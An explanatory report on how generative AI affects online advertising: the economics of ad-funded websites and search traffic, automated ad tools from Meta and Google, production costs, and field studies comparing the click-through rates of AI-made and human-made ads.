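# Generative AI and advertising markets: the cost of making ads, search clicks and ad-funded websites

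## How advertising pays for websites

Many websites are free to read and make their money from advertising. A news site or recipe blog publishes pages, a search engine sends people to them, and the site sells advertising space around the text. The search engine also benefits, because useful results bring people back to its results pages, where it sells its own advertisements. An intermediary company usually finds a buyer for the website's space and keeps a share of the price. This arrangement funded much of the open web, the websites that anyone can visit and link to, outside apps and closed platforms such as Facebook.

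Generative AI, software that produces text, images or video on request, affects online advertising by making ads cheaper to produce and by answering questions that people used to take to websites. IAB's *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026) puts US internet advertising revenue at $294.6 billion for 2025, of which ten companies took 84.1%. The accounting firm PwC carries out this yearly survey for the Interactive Advertising Bureau, an American trade association.

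### What advertisers count and pay for

An impression is one showing of an advertisement to one person. Advertisers buy impressions by the thousand, at a price called the CPM, short for "cost per mille". The click-through rate, or CTR, is the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions. The cost per click, or CPC, is the average amount the advertiser pays for each click. A conversion is the action the advertiser wants a person to take after clicking, usually a purchase.

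If a shoe shop buys 100,000 impressions at a CPM of $2.50, it spends $250. At a CTR of 0.2%, the shop gets 200 clicks at a CPC of $1.25. If eight of those 200 people buy shoes, the shop has spent $31.25 on advertising per sale. If a better picture doubles the CTR, the cost per click halves, but the shop still pays $250 for the space. Advertisers call the text, image or video of an advertisement the "creative", to distinguish it from the space. Better creative helps the website only indirectly, when an advertiser who gets more out of each impression bids more for it.

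Search engines instead charge advertisers for a text link on a results page only when somebody clicks on it, and a higher payment buys a higher position, according to the definitions in IAB's *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2023). A click on one of these links is a sponsored click, and a click on an ordinary result is an organic click. An organic click costs the website nothing and is what the search engine gives the website in the trade between them.

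### Selling the space

The oldest method is the direct sale, in which the site and an advertiser agree on a number of impressions, a period and a price. In *Appendix M* of its 2020 study of digital advertising, the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), explained that direct sales were never enough online because a site cannot know in advance how many people will visit, so it ends up with unsold space. Companies called ad networks bought this space at prices agreed beforehand. The site offered each unsold impression to the networks in order, from the highest price to the lowest, until one bought it.

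That system priced impressions without regard to who was looking at the page. Advertisers care a good deal about that, so most digital advertising is now sold by programmatic auction, which runs in real time for each impression. When a reader opens a page, several supply-side platforms, which sell on behalf of websites, receive a request to fill the space. They ask for bids from demand-side platforms, which buy on behalf of advertisers. Each demand-side platform bases its bid on its customers' campaigns and its data about the reader. The supply-side platforms rank the bids and pass the best to the site's own software, which compares them with any direct deals and picks the advertisement.

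At first these auctions typically followed second-price rules, under which the highest bidder wins but pays only what the runner-up bid. Many sites still offered each impression to the selling platforms one after another, so it could go to a platform near the top of the list when one further down would have paid more. From 2015 sites adopted header bidding, which lets the platforms bid at the same time. According to the CMA, the extra competition raised the price per impression. A site's income therefore depends on how many bidders compete for each impression at once, as well as on how many impressions it has.

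Intermediaries take a substantial share of advertisers' spending. The Association of National Advertisers' *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* followed $123 million that 21 advertisers spent on the open web and found that 29% went to transaction costs, mainly the fees of the buying and selling platforms. Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) gives 27.2% for the second quarter of 2026, but it is a looser guide to web pages because 41.6% of the spending it tracks goes to internet television. Google owns the largest exchange. It took about 20% of each auction, TechSpot reported from the US antitrust case in which Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopoly power in this market. Google therefore sends websites their visitors and also takes a commission on the ads those visitors see. It reports the commission business on a separate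 line of its accounts.

Publishers also earn money from native advertising and affiliate links. Native advertising is paid content that looks like the articles or answers around it, such as the rows of sponsored links that specialised networks supply under many news stories. With an affiliate link, the site recommends a product, links to a shop and collects a commission if the reader buys. If a million visitors each see one such link, 2% of them click, 3% of those buy and the commission is $5, the site earns $3,000. This income does not depend on CPM, but it still rises and falls with the number of visitors.

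### What a million visits earn

For space that a site sells by the impression, the arithmetic fits on one line:

revenue = visits × pages per visit × ads per page × CPM ÷ 1,000

A site with one million visits a month, 1.5 pages per visit, four advertisements on each page and a CPM of $2.50 shows 1,000,000 × 1.5 × 4 = 6 million impressions a month and earns 6,000 × $2.50 = $15,000. This CPM is what the site receives after intermediaries take their share. The $2.50 figure is realistic, because advertisers in the ANA study paid $123 million for 35.5 billion impressions, or $3.46 per thousand, which leaves about $2.46 after the intermediaries' 29%.

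In this example, 400,000 of the million visits come from search, and the site loses some of them. The 400,000 figure is on the high side, because SCL's *CMA publishes final report on online platforms and digital advertising market study* reports that UK newspapers and other publishers got almost 40% of their visits from Google and Facebook together.

| Search visits lost | Visits left | Revenue | CPM needed to earn $15,000 again |
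|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | $15,000 | $2.50 |
| A quarter | 900,000 | $13,500 | $2.78 |
| Half | 800,000 | $12,000 | $3.13 |
| All | 600,000 | $9,000 | $4.17 |

The share of revenue a site loses is the share of its visits that come from search multiplied by the share of those visits that disappear. If search traffic falls by half, a site that gets 40% of its visits from search loses 20% of its revenue, while a site whose readers mostly type in its address loses much less.

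The formula simplifies by assuming that every ad space sells and every visit earns the same amount. People who arrive from a search may read one page and leave. If the search visitors in the example view 1.2 pages each and everyone else views 1.7, the average is still 1.5, but losing a quarter of the search visits costs $1,200 a month instead of $1,500. Salaries and servers cost much the same however many people visit, so a site that spends $13,000 a month to earn $15,000 loses three quarters of its profit when revenue falls by a tenth.

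Ad prices also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The average CPM paid by advertisers in Fiducia's benchmark fell by a fifth, from $5.55 in the last quarter of 2025 to $4.42 in the first quarter of 2026. That drop is as large as the effect of losing half the search visits in the table. Some of it may reflect a change in which advertisers took part, since their number rose from 54 to 86. Either way, a publisher's advertising revenue in a single quarter is a poor guide to its traffic.

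### Three predictions about generative AI

People who reason this way about generative AI tend to make three predictions. First, cheaper ad production should bring more ads and more advertisers, because firms that could not afford a film crew can make ads with AI. Second, AI answers should replace visits to websites, because readers who find the answer on the results page have less reason to click through. A search after which the user visits no outside website is called a zero-click search. Third, ad-funded publishing should shrink as a result of these lost visits.

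In its 2026 report, IAB states as fact that generative AI has made ads cheaper to make, letting smaller advertisers into streaming video and retailers' advertising. It also states that AI summaries and chatbots have caused a significant loss of search referrals, the visits publishers get through links on search pages. Both claims may well be right, but neither comes from the report's survey, which measures revenue.

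An increase in advertisers could also offset a loss of visits. Suppose three advertisers bid CPMs of $4.00, $2.50 and $1.50 in a second-price auction, so the winner pays $2.50. Cheap ad production then brings in a local shop that has never run a campaign before, and it bids $3.13. The price rises to $3.13, which is enough for the site that lost half its search visits to earn $15,000 again. In general, if a fraction *v* of all visits disappears, the CPM has to rise by *v* ÷ (1 − *v*) to keep revenue the same: 11% for a loss of a tenth, 25% for a loss of a fifth, 67% for a loss of two fifths. Lost visits therefore shrink ad-funded publishing only if prices rise by less than this.

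New advertisers can buy space on social networks, search pages or online shops instead of on websites with articles. As long as those places have space to sell, a shortage of impressions on news sites need not push prices up very far. The IAB's examples of where small advertisers are going, streaming video and retailers' advertising, are mostly not article pages. Cheap AI-generated text also makes it easy to put up new websites, which adds impressions to the market while established sites are losing theirs.

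### Where the money was going before 2023

Newspapers had already been losing advertising revenue for years. Pew Research Center's *Newspapers Fact Sheet* (2023) estimates that American newspapers earned $49.4 billion from advertising in 2005 and $9.8 billion in 2022, a fall of 80%. Much of the loss was in print, but digital advertising barely grew. It made up 17% of newspapers' advertising revenue in 2011 and 48% in 2022, which works out to about $4.6 billion and $4.7 billion. These amounts are rough because the shares come from the few listed companies that publish them. Over the same eleven years, IAB's total for US internet advertising grew more than sixfold, from $31.7 billion to $209.7 billion.

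The websites of the 50 largest US newspapers averaged 13.9 million monthly visitors each at the end of 2020, 11.1 million a year later and 8.8 million at the end of 2022, a fall of about 20% each year. ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of that period, and Google did not launch AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes on its ordinary results page, until 2024. Part of the drop was surely a return to normal after a year of pandemic and election news, since the 2022 figure is still slightly above the one for 2014. The average time spent on each visit also fell, from 2.6 minutes in 2014 to 1.5 in 2022. Attributing the whole decline since 2020 to AI would therefore include at least two years of losses that it did not cause.

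Advertisers were moving their spending to search, social media and retail media, the advertising that shops such as Amazon sell on their own sites and increasingly elsewhere. In the UK, Google and Facebook earned about 80% of the roughly £14 billion that advertisers spent online in 2019, according to Wiggin's *Competition and Markets Authority publishes the final report on its market study*. In the US, IAB's 2022 figures give a baseline from before AI answers that can be compared with its 2025 figures.

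| US internet advertising | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All formats | $209.7bn | $294.6bn | +40% |
| Search | $84.4bn | $114.2bn | +35% |
| Social media | $59.7bn | $117.7bn | +97% |
| Retail media | $37.5bn | $63.4bn | +69% |
| Display (banners, native and similar) | $63.5bn | $81.6bn | +29% |

Social and retail media overlap with the other rows, so the rows do not add up to the total. Social media advertising grew only 3.6% in 2022. IAB attributed this to a weak economy and to Apple's App Tracking Transparency, a setting that makes targeting harder by restricting how apps track iPhone users. Part of the growth since then is a recovery from that weak year.

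The ten largest sellers had 76.8% of the market in 2022, slightly less than the year before, and 84.1% in 2025. The companies ranked 11th to 25th lost slightly more than the top ten gained, as their share fell from 16.4% to 8.3%. The share of all smaller companies rose from 6.8% to 7.5%. This is a reason not to treat the top ten's growing share as a direct measure of what small sites have lost. It does not prove that small websites are doing fine, because companies change rank and merge, and many of the small ones do not publish anything.

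The shift is forecast to continue in 2026. WARC Media, a research company, expects social media, search and retail media to take 66.4% of the $1.34 trillion spent on advertising worldwide, according to Podnews' *Global advertising spend surges 11.9% to $1.34trn this year despite consumer caution* (2026). WARC expects publishing to shrink by 2.4%, according to Rijo (2026), *WARC forecasts social media ad spend gains 21.3% to $394.6bn in 2026*. These forecasts are uncertain. WARC raised its estimate of total growth from 8.9% to 11.9% between June and October, while the agency group WPP Media, which uses other definitions, forecast 4.4% in June. WARC attributes part of the growth to corporate investment in AI, including new technology businesses that advertise to find customers. It expects technology and electronics to be the fastest-growing product category, at 20.7%, with about 40% of that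 category's spending going to social media.

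## What an advertisement costs to make with AI tools

Much of the money spent on advertising is going to social media and search, where the platforms have automated most of an advertiser's work. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, sells automated campaigns under the name Advantage+. Google has Performance Max, which spreads one campaign over search pages, YouTube, Gmail and other companies' websites. It also has AI Max, a setting for ordinary search campaigns. These tools can write or adapt ads as well as place them. Neither company charges extra for this, since both make their money selling ad space.

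### From a product page to a running campaign

With Performance Max, a shop gives Google the address of a product page, a daily budget and a goal such as purchases. Google's software uses the page to draft headlines, descriptions and images, which the shop can edit or replace. It then combines these into ads for different places, such as a text link on a search page or a picture with a caption in Gmail. AI Max starts from an existing search campaign. It adapts the ad text to what the person typed, and according to AdExchanger it tends to bid on searches the advertiser would not otherwise have targeted.

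Meta's Advantage+ needs an objective, a budget, a country and some pictures, videos or text. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the conditions for full automation. The advertiser sets one budget for the whole campaign and lets Meta divide it. Meta treats the advertiser's description of the audience as a suggestion, with location and minimum age as the practical limits. The advertiser must also let the ads run anywhere on Meta's services, since excluding even one placement ends the campaign's automated status.

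When somebody opens Instagram, a system called Andromeda narrows tens of millions of candidate ads to a few thousand, and a model called GEM ranks those. Meta's auction scores each ad roughly like this:

score = bid × predicted chance of the action + ad quality

If a shop bids $10 for a purchase and Meta predicts that 2% of viewers will buy, the first term of the ad's score is 20 cents. With a picture that raises the prediction to 2.5%, the shop can bid $8 and keep the same score, so better ads make ad space cheaper.

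When Meta launched Advantage+ shopping campaigns in August 2022, it offered to test up to 150 creative combinations automatically. An advertiser needs only five images, five headlines and six captions to make 150. Meta's software shows the combinations to people, updates its predictions and moves impressions towards the ones predicted to do best. Because different combinations reach different people, the advertiser learns which one the software showed most, but much less about which one is better.

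### How many advertisers use them

Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, said in the company's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that over 9 million small businesses use at least one of its AI creative tools, and that adoption of image generation had more than doubled during the quarter. Google reports that half a million advertisers use AI Max. In July 2025, it told investors that more than two million advertisers used the asset-generation tools that feed campaigns such as Performance Max.

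The figures measure different things. The 9 million may include a bakery that once let Meta extend the background of a photograph, while AI Max is a setting for a whole search campaign. Some use may not be deliberate. *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026) reports that agencies complained Advantage+ had added translations, extra links and AI images to ads although they had not opted in, and that one agency, Exverus, pulled live ads.

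Spending is a better guide. Li said Advantage+ "end-to-end" campaigns were running at over $75 billion a year, which is about 32% of Meta's annualised advertising revenue that quarter. In autumn 2025 Marketing Dive reported a figure of over $60 billion, about 30% on the same calculation. The dollar amount grew by a quarter in nine months, but Meta's advertising revenue grew nearly as fast, so the share barely changed.

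In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Meta wanted brands to be able to create and target ads entirely with AI by the end of 2026. According to Verdict's summary of the report, a brand would upload a product image and set a budget, and Meta would generate the pictures, video and text. Keegan adds in *Meta aims to fully automate ad creation with AI by 2026* (2025) that a business could provide its web address instead of an image.

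With four weeks of 2026 left, Meta has come close to what the Journal described in targeting and delivery, but less close in creation. *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026) describes a suite, announced in June, for which advertisers supply only context and guidance. New terms in force since 30 October also let Meta crawl advertisers' websites, according to *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (Rijo, 2026). But in October Meta was still testing its importing and creative-insight features, according to *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026* (Hutchinson, 2026). The Ads Creative Studio, described in MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026), edits one video into versions with different lengths, sound, captions or end scenes. A shop content with still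 pictures can probably already do most of what the Journal described, but a brand that wants a finished film from one photograph probably cannot.

Sellers have reasons to count generously, so an outside count from the US midterm elections of November 2026 is useful. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), which drew on the journalism institute Poynter. The multiple is large mainly because the implied 2024 spending was only about $60,000. The $187 million was spent on showing the ads, not making them. It is also under 2% of the $10.8 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact forecast in 2025 for the whole election cycle.

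About 90% of those ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Both parties can buy the same tools at the same price, so the gap must have another cause, perhaps how each side expects voters to react. The ads ranged from substitutes for stock footage, which clearly save money, to a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% did not disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). Such counts are probably too low, because an unlabelled AI-generated street scene is easy to miss.

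### What a seller's average can tell an advertiser

Google reports 15% more conversions or value from its AI-powered campaigns. That figure can be far from the gain an advertiser wants to know, which is how much its sales rose compared with what it would have sold in the same weeks without the tool.

Businesses that switch on a new type of campaign tend to be the ones with growing budgets and working systems for tracking purchases. If their sales would have risen by 10% anyway and the tool adds 5%, a before-and-after comparison gives an increase of 15.5%, most of which would have happened without the tool.

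Platforms also count sales that the ad did not cause. If somebody searches for a shop by name, clicks on its ad and buys, the platform counts a conversion, even though the free link below would have led to the same purchase. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) measured this at eBay in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*. When the company stopped advertising on searches for its own name, 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through organic results. Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, said AI Max had unlocked "billions of net-new queries", but a search that is new to a campaign may come from a customer the shop already had.

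Meta's evidence for Advantage+ shopping campaigns is better because it came from A/B tests, which divide people between two versions of a campaign. In 15 such tests, the cost per purchase was 12% lower than in the advertisers' usual campaigns, which means about 14% more purchases for the same money. Meta ran the study and published the average, so outsiders cannot see how much the results varied. Audience, placement, budget and creative also changed together in the tests, so any one of them could account for the gain. Changing who sees an ad, without changing its picture or text, can produce gains that large. In its July call, Meta credited new models for understanding users and ranking ads with an 8.3% increase in ad clicks and a 15.7% increase in conversions on Facebook.

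### Breaking even on a $20 advertisement

Suppose an advertiser earns 20 cents from each click and pays 15 cents per click for the ad space. That leaves 5 cents per click towards the cost of making the ad.

clicks to break even = cost of the creative ÷ (earnings per click − cost per click)

If an advertiser earns $0.05 per click after paying for the click, it needs 2,000 ÷ 0.05 = 40,000 clicks to recover the cost of a $2,000 creative and 400 clicks to recover the cost of a $20 one. The difference in total outlay matters even more to a small firm. At $0.15 each, 40,000 clicks cost $6,000, so the advertiser has to spend $8,000 before it breaks even, compared with $80 for the cheaper creative.

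A local shop that can attract at most 5,000 clicks, and earns $250 from them before the cost of the ad, would lose money on a $2,000 ad but make $230 with a $20 one. The prediction that AI tools will bring in more advertisers rests on this reasoning. It assumes that the $20 ad earns as much per click as the $2,000 one, which depends on how people respond to AI-made ads.

Larger advertisers gain in another way, by making more versions of an ad and keeping the best. Suppose one buys 100,000 clicks at 15 cents each. Each version earns between 14 and 26 cents a click, with every value equally likely, and the advertiser can tell which version earns the most.

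| Versions made | Average earnings per click of the best | Profit at $2,000 a version | Profit at $20 a version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0¢ | $3,000 | $4,980 |
| 2 | 22.0¢ | $3,000 | $6,960 |
| 5 | 24.0¢ | −$1,000 | $8,900 |
| 10 | 24.9¢ | −$10,091 | $9,709 |
| 24 | 25.5¢ | −$37,480 | $10,040 |

The advertiser makes one or two versions of an ad when each costs $2,000, and about 24 when each costs $20. Most of its extra profit at the lower price comes from choosing among the versions, and a smaller part comes from the $1,980 saved on the first one.

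The table makes the tools look better than they are, because finding the best version is expensive. Suppose a sale is worth $10, and one version sells to 2% of the people who click and another to 2.5%. A standard test needs about 14,000 clicks on each version to detect that difference reliably. Those clicks cost $2,100 per version, roughly the price of the old creative, although they also bring in sales. An advertiser with 100,000 clicks can compare seven versions this way. The shop with 5,000 clicks has too few to compare even two, so it has to rely on Meta's or Google's predictions, which draw on other advertisers' results.

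Somebody also has to check the output. Since 30 October, Meta's terms have made advertisers solely responsible for its AI edits, Rijo reported. If an employee on $30 an hour spends six minutes on each of 150 combinations, the checking costs $450, more than twenty times the cost of the $20 creative. A shop can skip the checking and accept the risk instead.

### How much of the saving goes to the platforms

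An ad that is cheaper to make does not by itself lead an existing advertiser to bid more. The cost of making an ad does not depend on how many clicks it gets, so an advertiser that earns 20 cents a click can pay up to 20 cents for one whether the ad cost $20 or $2,000 to make. Click prices rise because new advertisers join the auction, and because an advertiser that finds a version earning 25 cents a click can bid more than 20 cents.

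The advertiser with 40,000 clicks saves $1,980 on its creative. If the extra bidding raises the price of a click from 15 to 16 cents, the advertiser pays $400 more for ad space, so about a fifth of the saving goes to the platform. At 18 cents it pays $1,200 more, about 60% of the saving, and at just under 20 cents the whole saving goes to the platform. Advertisers that still pay $2,000 for creative are worst off, because they face the higher click price without the saving. At 18 cents a click, they need 100,000 clicks to break even.

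Meta's prices have moved in this direction. Its average price per ad rose 12% in the second quarter of 2026 while impressions rose 14%. In the third quarter the price rose 14% and impressions 10%, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Adding that many impressions would normally lower prices, so demand must have grown a good deal. Meta attributed the second-quarter price increase to better ad performance, a stronger economy than a year earlier and exchange rates, and did not mention new advertisers. Data on the number of active advertisers and what each one pays would show how much of the increase comes from new advertisers.

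### Measured savings

The drop from $2,000 to $20 is an assumption, and the measured savings are mostly smaller. In *Supporting Content Marketing with Natural Language Generation* (Reisenbichler, Reutterer and colleagues, 2022), a language model from before ChatGPT drafted web pages designed to rank well in search results, and a person edited them. In field experiments in two industries, the edited pages ranked higher than pages by human writers, including specialists in search rankings, and cost substantially less. The human editor remained essential. Because the pages were meant to attract unpaid search clicks, the result applies only loosely to paid ads.

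In the closest thing to a direct test, Ju and Aral (2025, *Collaborating with AI Agents*) randomly assigned 2,310 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on ads for a large think tank. The teams produced 11,138 ads. People working with AI produced 60% more per worker and wrote better copy, while pairs of people made better images. When the researchers ran the ads, both kinds of team's ads performed about equally well.

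A 60% increase in output per worker means each ad took 37.5% less human time. If labour were the whole cost, a $2,000 ad would cost $1,250 to make and break even at 25,000 clicks. That saving is useful but far too small to make advertising worthwhile for the shop with 5,000 clicks. However, the experiment had a person working on every ad, while Meta's and Google's automated tools can make ads without one. The experiment also used an agent from early 2025, and models have improved greatly since.

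Companies' own statements fall between these figures. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that AI was saving it $10 million a year in marketing, $6 million of it on producing images. The snack maker Mondelez told Reuters in 2025 that it expected a new tool to cut the production cost of marketing content by 30% to 50%. At the low end, the prediction market Kalshi aired a commercial during the 2025 NBA finals that its maker said cost about $2,000. All three companies had reasons to publicize low costs. Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Mondelez's number was a forecast. Kalshi's ad is good evidence of what one skilled person could do, but it was deliberately absurd, and a carmaker that needs its actual car to look right on screen would have to spend more.

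### Agencies, copywriters and designers

Agencies that charge by the hour lose income when an ad takes fewer hours to make. If each ad takes 37.5% fewer hours, clients would have to order 60% more ads to keep the same number of agency staff busy. The table of versions suggests clients may want far more than that, but most of the extra versions will be automatic variations on an existing picture, and clients will not pay agencies by the hour for those. Checking the variations and keeping them consistent with the brand may be a better business. Meta says it designed its new creative system from the start to work with agencies' software.

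Job cuts at the large agency groups are weak evidence of AI's effects. WPP went from about 114,000 employees at the end of 2023 to 108,000 a year later, but it was also losing clients. Omnicom announced 4,000 job cuts in December 2025, just after it had bought its rival Interpublic, and merging companies usually cut jobs.

Freelance markets allow a cleaner comparison because they include both jobs that AI does well and jobs that it does not. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, postings for writing and coding jobs on a large freelancing platform had fallen 21% relative to jobs that depend more on manual skills. Image generators reduced postings for image work by 17%. Both figures measure demand on one platform, and some of that demand may have moved elsewhere. They also reflect the effects of models that are now several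 generations old, and they cover all kinds of writing and image work, not only advertising.

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs across the US economy that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, and it sees AI weighing on jobs in marketing and graphic design, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count relies on the reasons companies give, and some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. It also leaves out freelance copywriters whom companies stop hiring.

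## Do AI-made advertisements get more clicks?

A $20 advertisement saves money only if people respond to it about as well as to a $2,000 one. In tests on live ads, they usually do. The study covering the most advertisers found no reliable difference in click-through rate between AI-made and human-made images. Smaller experiments found gains for AI, of 19% and 51% in two cases, but each used AI in a way that many advertisers do not.

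Live tests matter because people's opinions about ads are a weak guide to what they click on. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), participants choosing between ads picked the AI-generated one 59.1% of the time. But in Ju and Aral's *Collaborating with AI Agents*, an experiment with human and AI teammates, people's ratings of how likely they were to click on an ad did not predict its click-through rate (CTR) once it ran. Teams working with AI wrote better copy, which raised CTR by about 1%, too little to show up in the overall comparison.

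### Matched ads on Taboola's network

Taboola places rows of sponsored links on news sites such as NBC News and USA Today. In July 2023 it released the GenAI Ad Maker, a free tool that made pictures with the image model Stable Diffusion 2 and wrote captions with GPT-3.5. For *AI in disguise* (2025), Exner, Hartmann and colleagues obtained data on every English-language ad on the network from 3 June to 15 August 2023, a total of 305,121 ads from 7,074 advertisers, with 16.4 billion impressions.

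The researchers compared "sibling" ads, which the same advertiser created on the same day for the same campaign, with the same landing page. Comparing all the AI images with all the human ones would have been misleading, because only 6.25% of advertisers tried the tool and they chose which campaigns to use it for. The researchers kept only groups that contained both AI-made and human-made images. They stopped counting a group's clicks once the advertiser withdrew one of its ads, because advertisers leave successful ads running and those would have weighed too heavily. This left 4,633 ads from 202 advertisers.

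In the matched set, AI images had a click-through rate of 0.76% and human images 0.65%, a gap of 17%. Comparing sibling ads only with each other removed this gap. The estimated rate for AI images was then 7% lower than for human ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% lower to 6% higher. Controlling for the captions, the pictures' visual features and the price of the ad space changed the estimate to 4% lower, still well within the margin of error.

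A gap can vanish like this when AI images get a larger share of their impressions than human-made images do in campaigns that do well anyway. Suppose every ad has a CTR of 1% in campaign A and 0.5% in campaign B, whether AI or a person made the image. If the AI images get 100,000 impressions in each campaign, their overall CTR is 0.75%. If the human-made images get 100,000 in A and 300,000 in B, their overall CTR is 0.625%. The AI images' overall CTR is then 20% higher, even though both kinds of image had the same CTR within each campaign.

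The sibling design cannot control for every choice the advertiser makes. A shop might add an AI picture only when its own photographs are poor, which would make AI pictures look more effective than they are. Pictures that advertisers made with other AI tools and uploaded themselves also count as human-made, which would make any real difference look smaller. Taboola's staff and advertisers told the researchers that such uploads were rare.

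This work has been reported with different figures, so it can look like two or three studies. The 16 billion impressions cover all the network's ads for the summer, while the comparison of AI and human images rests on the 4,633 siblings, with 369.5 million impressions. *AI in Disguise* (Netzer, 2026), an abstract for a marketing forum, gives both figures. Exner and colleagues issued a later version in December 2025 with a fifth author, Ziqian Ding. Taboola announced the results in January 2026 with a third figure, more than 500 million impressions. PPC Land, a trade news site, dated the data to 2025, but the ads ran in 2023, so the tests involved an image model that is now four years old.

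Taboola supplied the data and has a commercial interest in the result, since it owns the tool in the study and earns money when advertisers spend more on its network. Through Realize, its service for buying ads, Taboola uses the study to recommend the tool and tells advertisers that AI images "increase or maintain" CTR. It quotes the raw CTRs of 0.76% and 0.65% as well as the sibling comparison. The university researchers conclude more modestly that AI images perform about as well as human-made ones on average and cost far less.

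### Ads that look like AI

The researchers also asked whether it matters if people can tell that an image is AI-made. They paid five people per image to rate all 1,751 pictures in the matched set on a scale from "definitely human-made" to "definitely AI-generated". The raters thought 25% of the human-made pictures were likely or definitely AI. For 59% of the AI pictures, they were unsure or guessed that a human had made them.

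| CTR of the matched ads | Did not look like AI | Looked like AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made image | 0.79% | 0.62% |
| Human-made image | 0.67% | 0.55% |

These raw averages have the weakness already described, but the pattern holds in the sibling comparison. AI images that raters thought were definitely human-made got about 33% more clicks than human-made images with the same rating, while AI images that looked definitely artificial got about 21% fewer. The difference is zero at a score of 0.55, on a scale from 0 (definitely human) to 1 (definitely AI). The average AI image in the study scored 0.49, so the average effect is close to zero.

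Exner and colleagues attribute this to an aversion to AI. Another explanation is that viewers dislike garish or faulty pictures, whoever made them. Strong colour and text in the picture both made people suspect AI, and image models of 2023 often garbled text. Human-made pictures that looked like AI had the lowest CTR, which fits this second explanation. But after the researchers controlled for colour, faces and other visual features, looking artificial hurt AI images much more than human-made ones. The cause could be aversion to AI or mistakes such as a malformed hand, which the controls did not cover.

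The finding is also less useful to an advertiser than it sounds. An AI image that passes for a photograph is also a good AI image, and selecting the good images from any group raises the average. The advertiser has to identify those images, either by asking people or by testing the ads. Newer image models should make this easier. According to MediaCat's *Disguised AI ads outperform human ones*, the later version of the paper tested models from 2024 and 2025, which produced more convincing pictures, though people still sometimes recognised them as AI-made.

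Large faces made pictures look human-made, and the tool produced large faces slightly more often than human designers did. Small and inexperienced advertisers gained relatively more from AI images. Arbitrage advertisers, who buy cheap clicks to a page full of more expensive ads, did worse with AI images, perhaps because they had already refined their own pictures through constant testing.

### Editing an ad or starting from scratch

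Hyesoo Lee, Vilma Todri, Panagiotis Adamopoulos and Anindya Ghose, of New York University and Emory University, compared ads designed by human experts, the same ads altered by an image model (for example, by changing the background or a face), and ads made entirely by the model. According to the abstract in Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025), ads made entirely by AI raised click-through rates by up to 19% in the field, while the altered ads did no better than the human originals.

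The field test advertised beauty products on the Google Display Network, which puts banners on other companies' websites and apps. Dataïads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, a post by a company that sells AI ad software, reports CTRs of 3.73% for the human ads and 4.44% for the fully AI-made ones. The test had 105,999 impressions and ten versions of the campaign. If the impressions were spread evenly, each version had about 10,600, and the 95% confidence interval for the relative gain in CTR runs from about 5% to 33%. So the fully AI-made ads probably did better, but the size of the gain is quite uncertain.

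The researchers attribute the difference between the two AI methods to how much freedom the model had. A model starting from nothing can make the layout, colours and lighting fit together, while a model editing an ad has to work around somebody else's design, and viewers in the laboratory found the edited ads less realistic. A simpler explanation is that image models were bad at editing when the researchers made the ads. Lee, Adamopoulos and colleagues had already found the same pattern in laboratory experiments in *The Impact of Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2024), and editing has improved a lot since then. The difference matters to small businesses because much of what Meta's tools do is editing.

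Dataïads reports an extra gain of about 15% when AI also designed the product's packaging. A shop can use that gain only if it changes its real packaging to match, since otherwise the ad shows a bottle that customers cannot buy.

### Generating many images and testing them

Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura used AI to search for good images instead of accepting the first ones it produced. *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising* describes their system, which adds two prediction models to an image generator. One predicts how many people will click on an image, and the other predicts whether the company will accept it as suitable for its brand. They tested images on real users in rounds, choosing each round to teach the models as much as possible, and updated the models with the results. Their institution funded the work, so no advertising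 platform had a stake in it.

*AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026), a press release from the study's publisher, INFORMS, describes an Instagram test for a company that sells outdoor activities. Images from an AI system that predicts clicks had an average click-through rate of 0.98%, which was 51% higher than the 0.65% for a professional designer's images. A second AI system, which picked images only for their beauty, reached 0.78%. So about two fifths of the improvement over the designer came from attractive AI images, and three fifths came from predicting clicks. A designer who received the same test results might also have improved.

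Eighteen months later, during the company's main booking season, the researchers ran the system again without retraining it. Its images had a CTR of 3.38%, compared with 3.24% for the company's current human-made campaign. INFORMS presents this as evidence that the gain lasts, but the gain had shrunk from 51% to 4%. The designers may have improved, or what the models learned about good pictures may have become outdated. Both CTRs were several times higher than before, so the season or the audience mattered far more than whether the images were made by AI or people.

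*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes a similar search. A language model produced variants of human-written messages, a prediction model ranked them, and the language model refined them again. The researchers then ran 50 messages in a live test that gave the better ones more impressions as results came in. The six best were all AI-refined, and the top one got 45.1% more engagement than the best human message.

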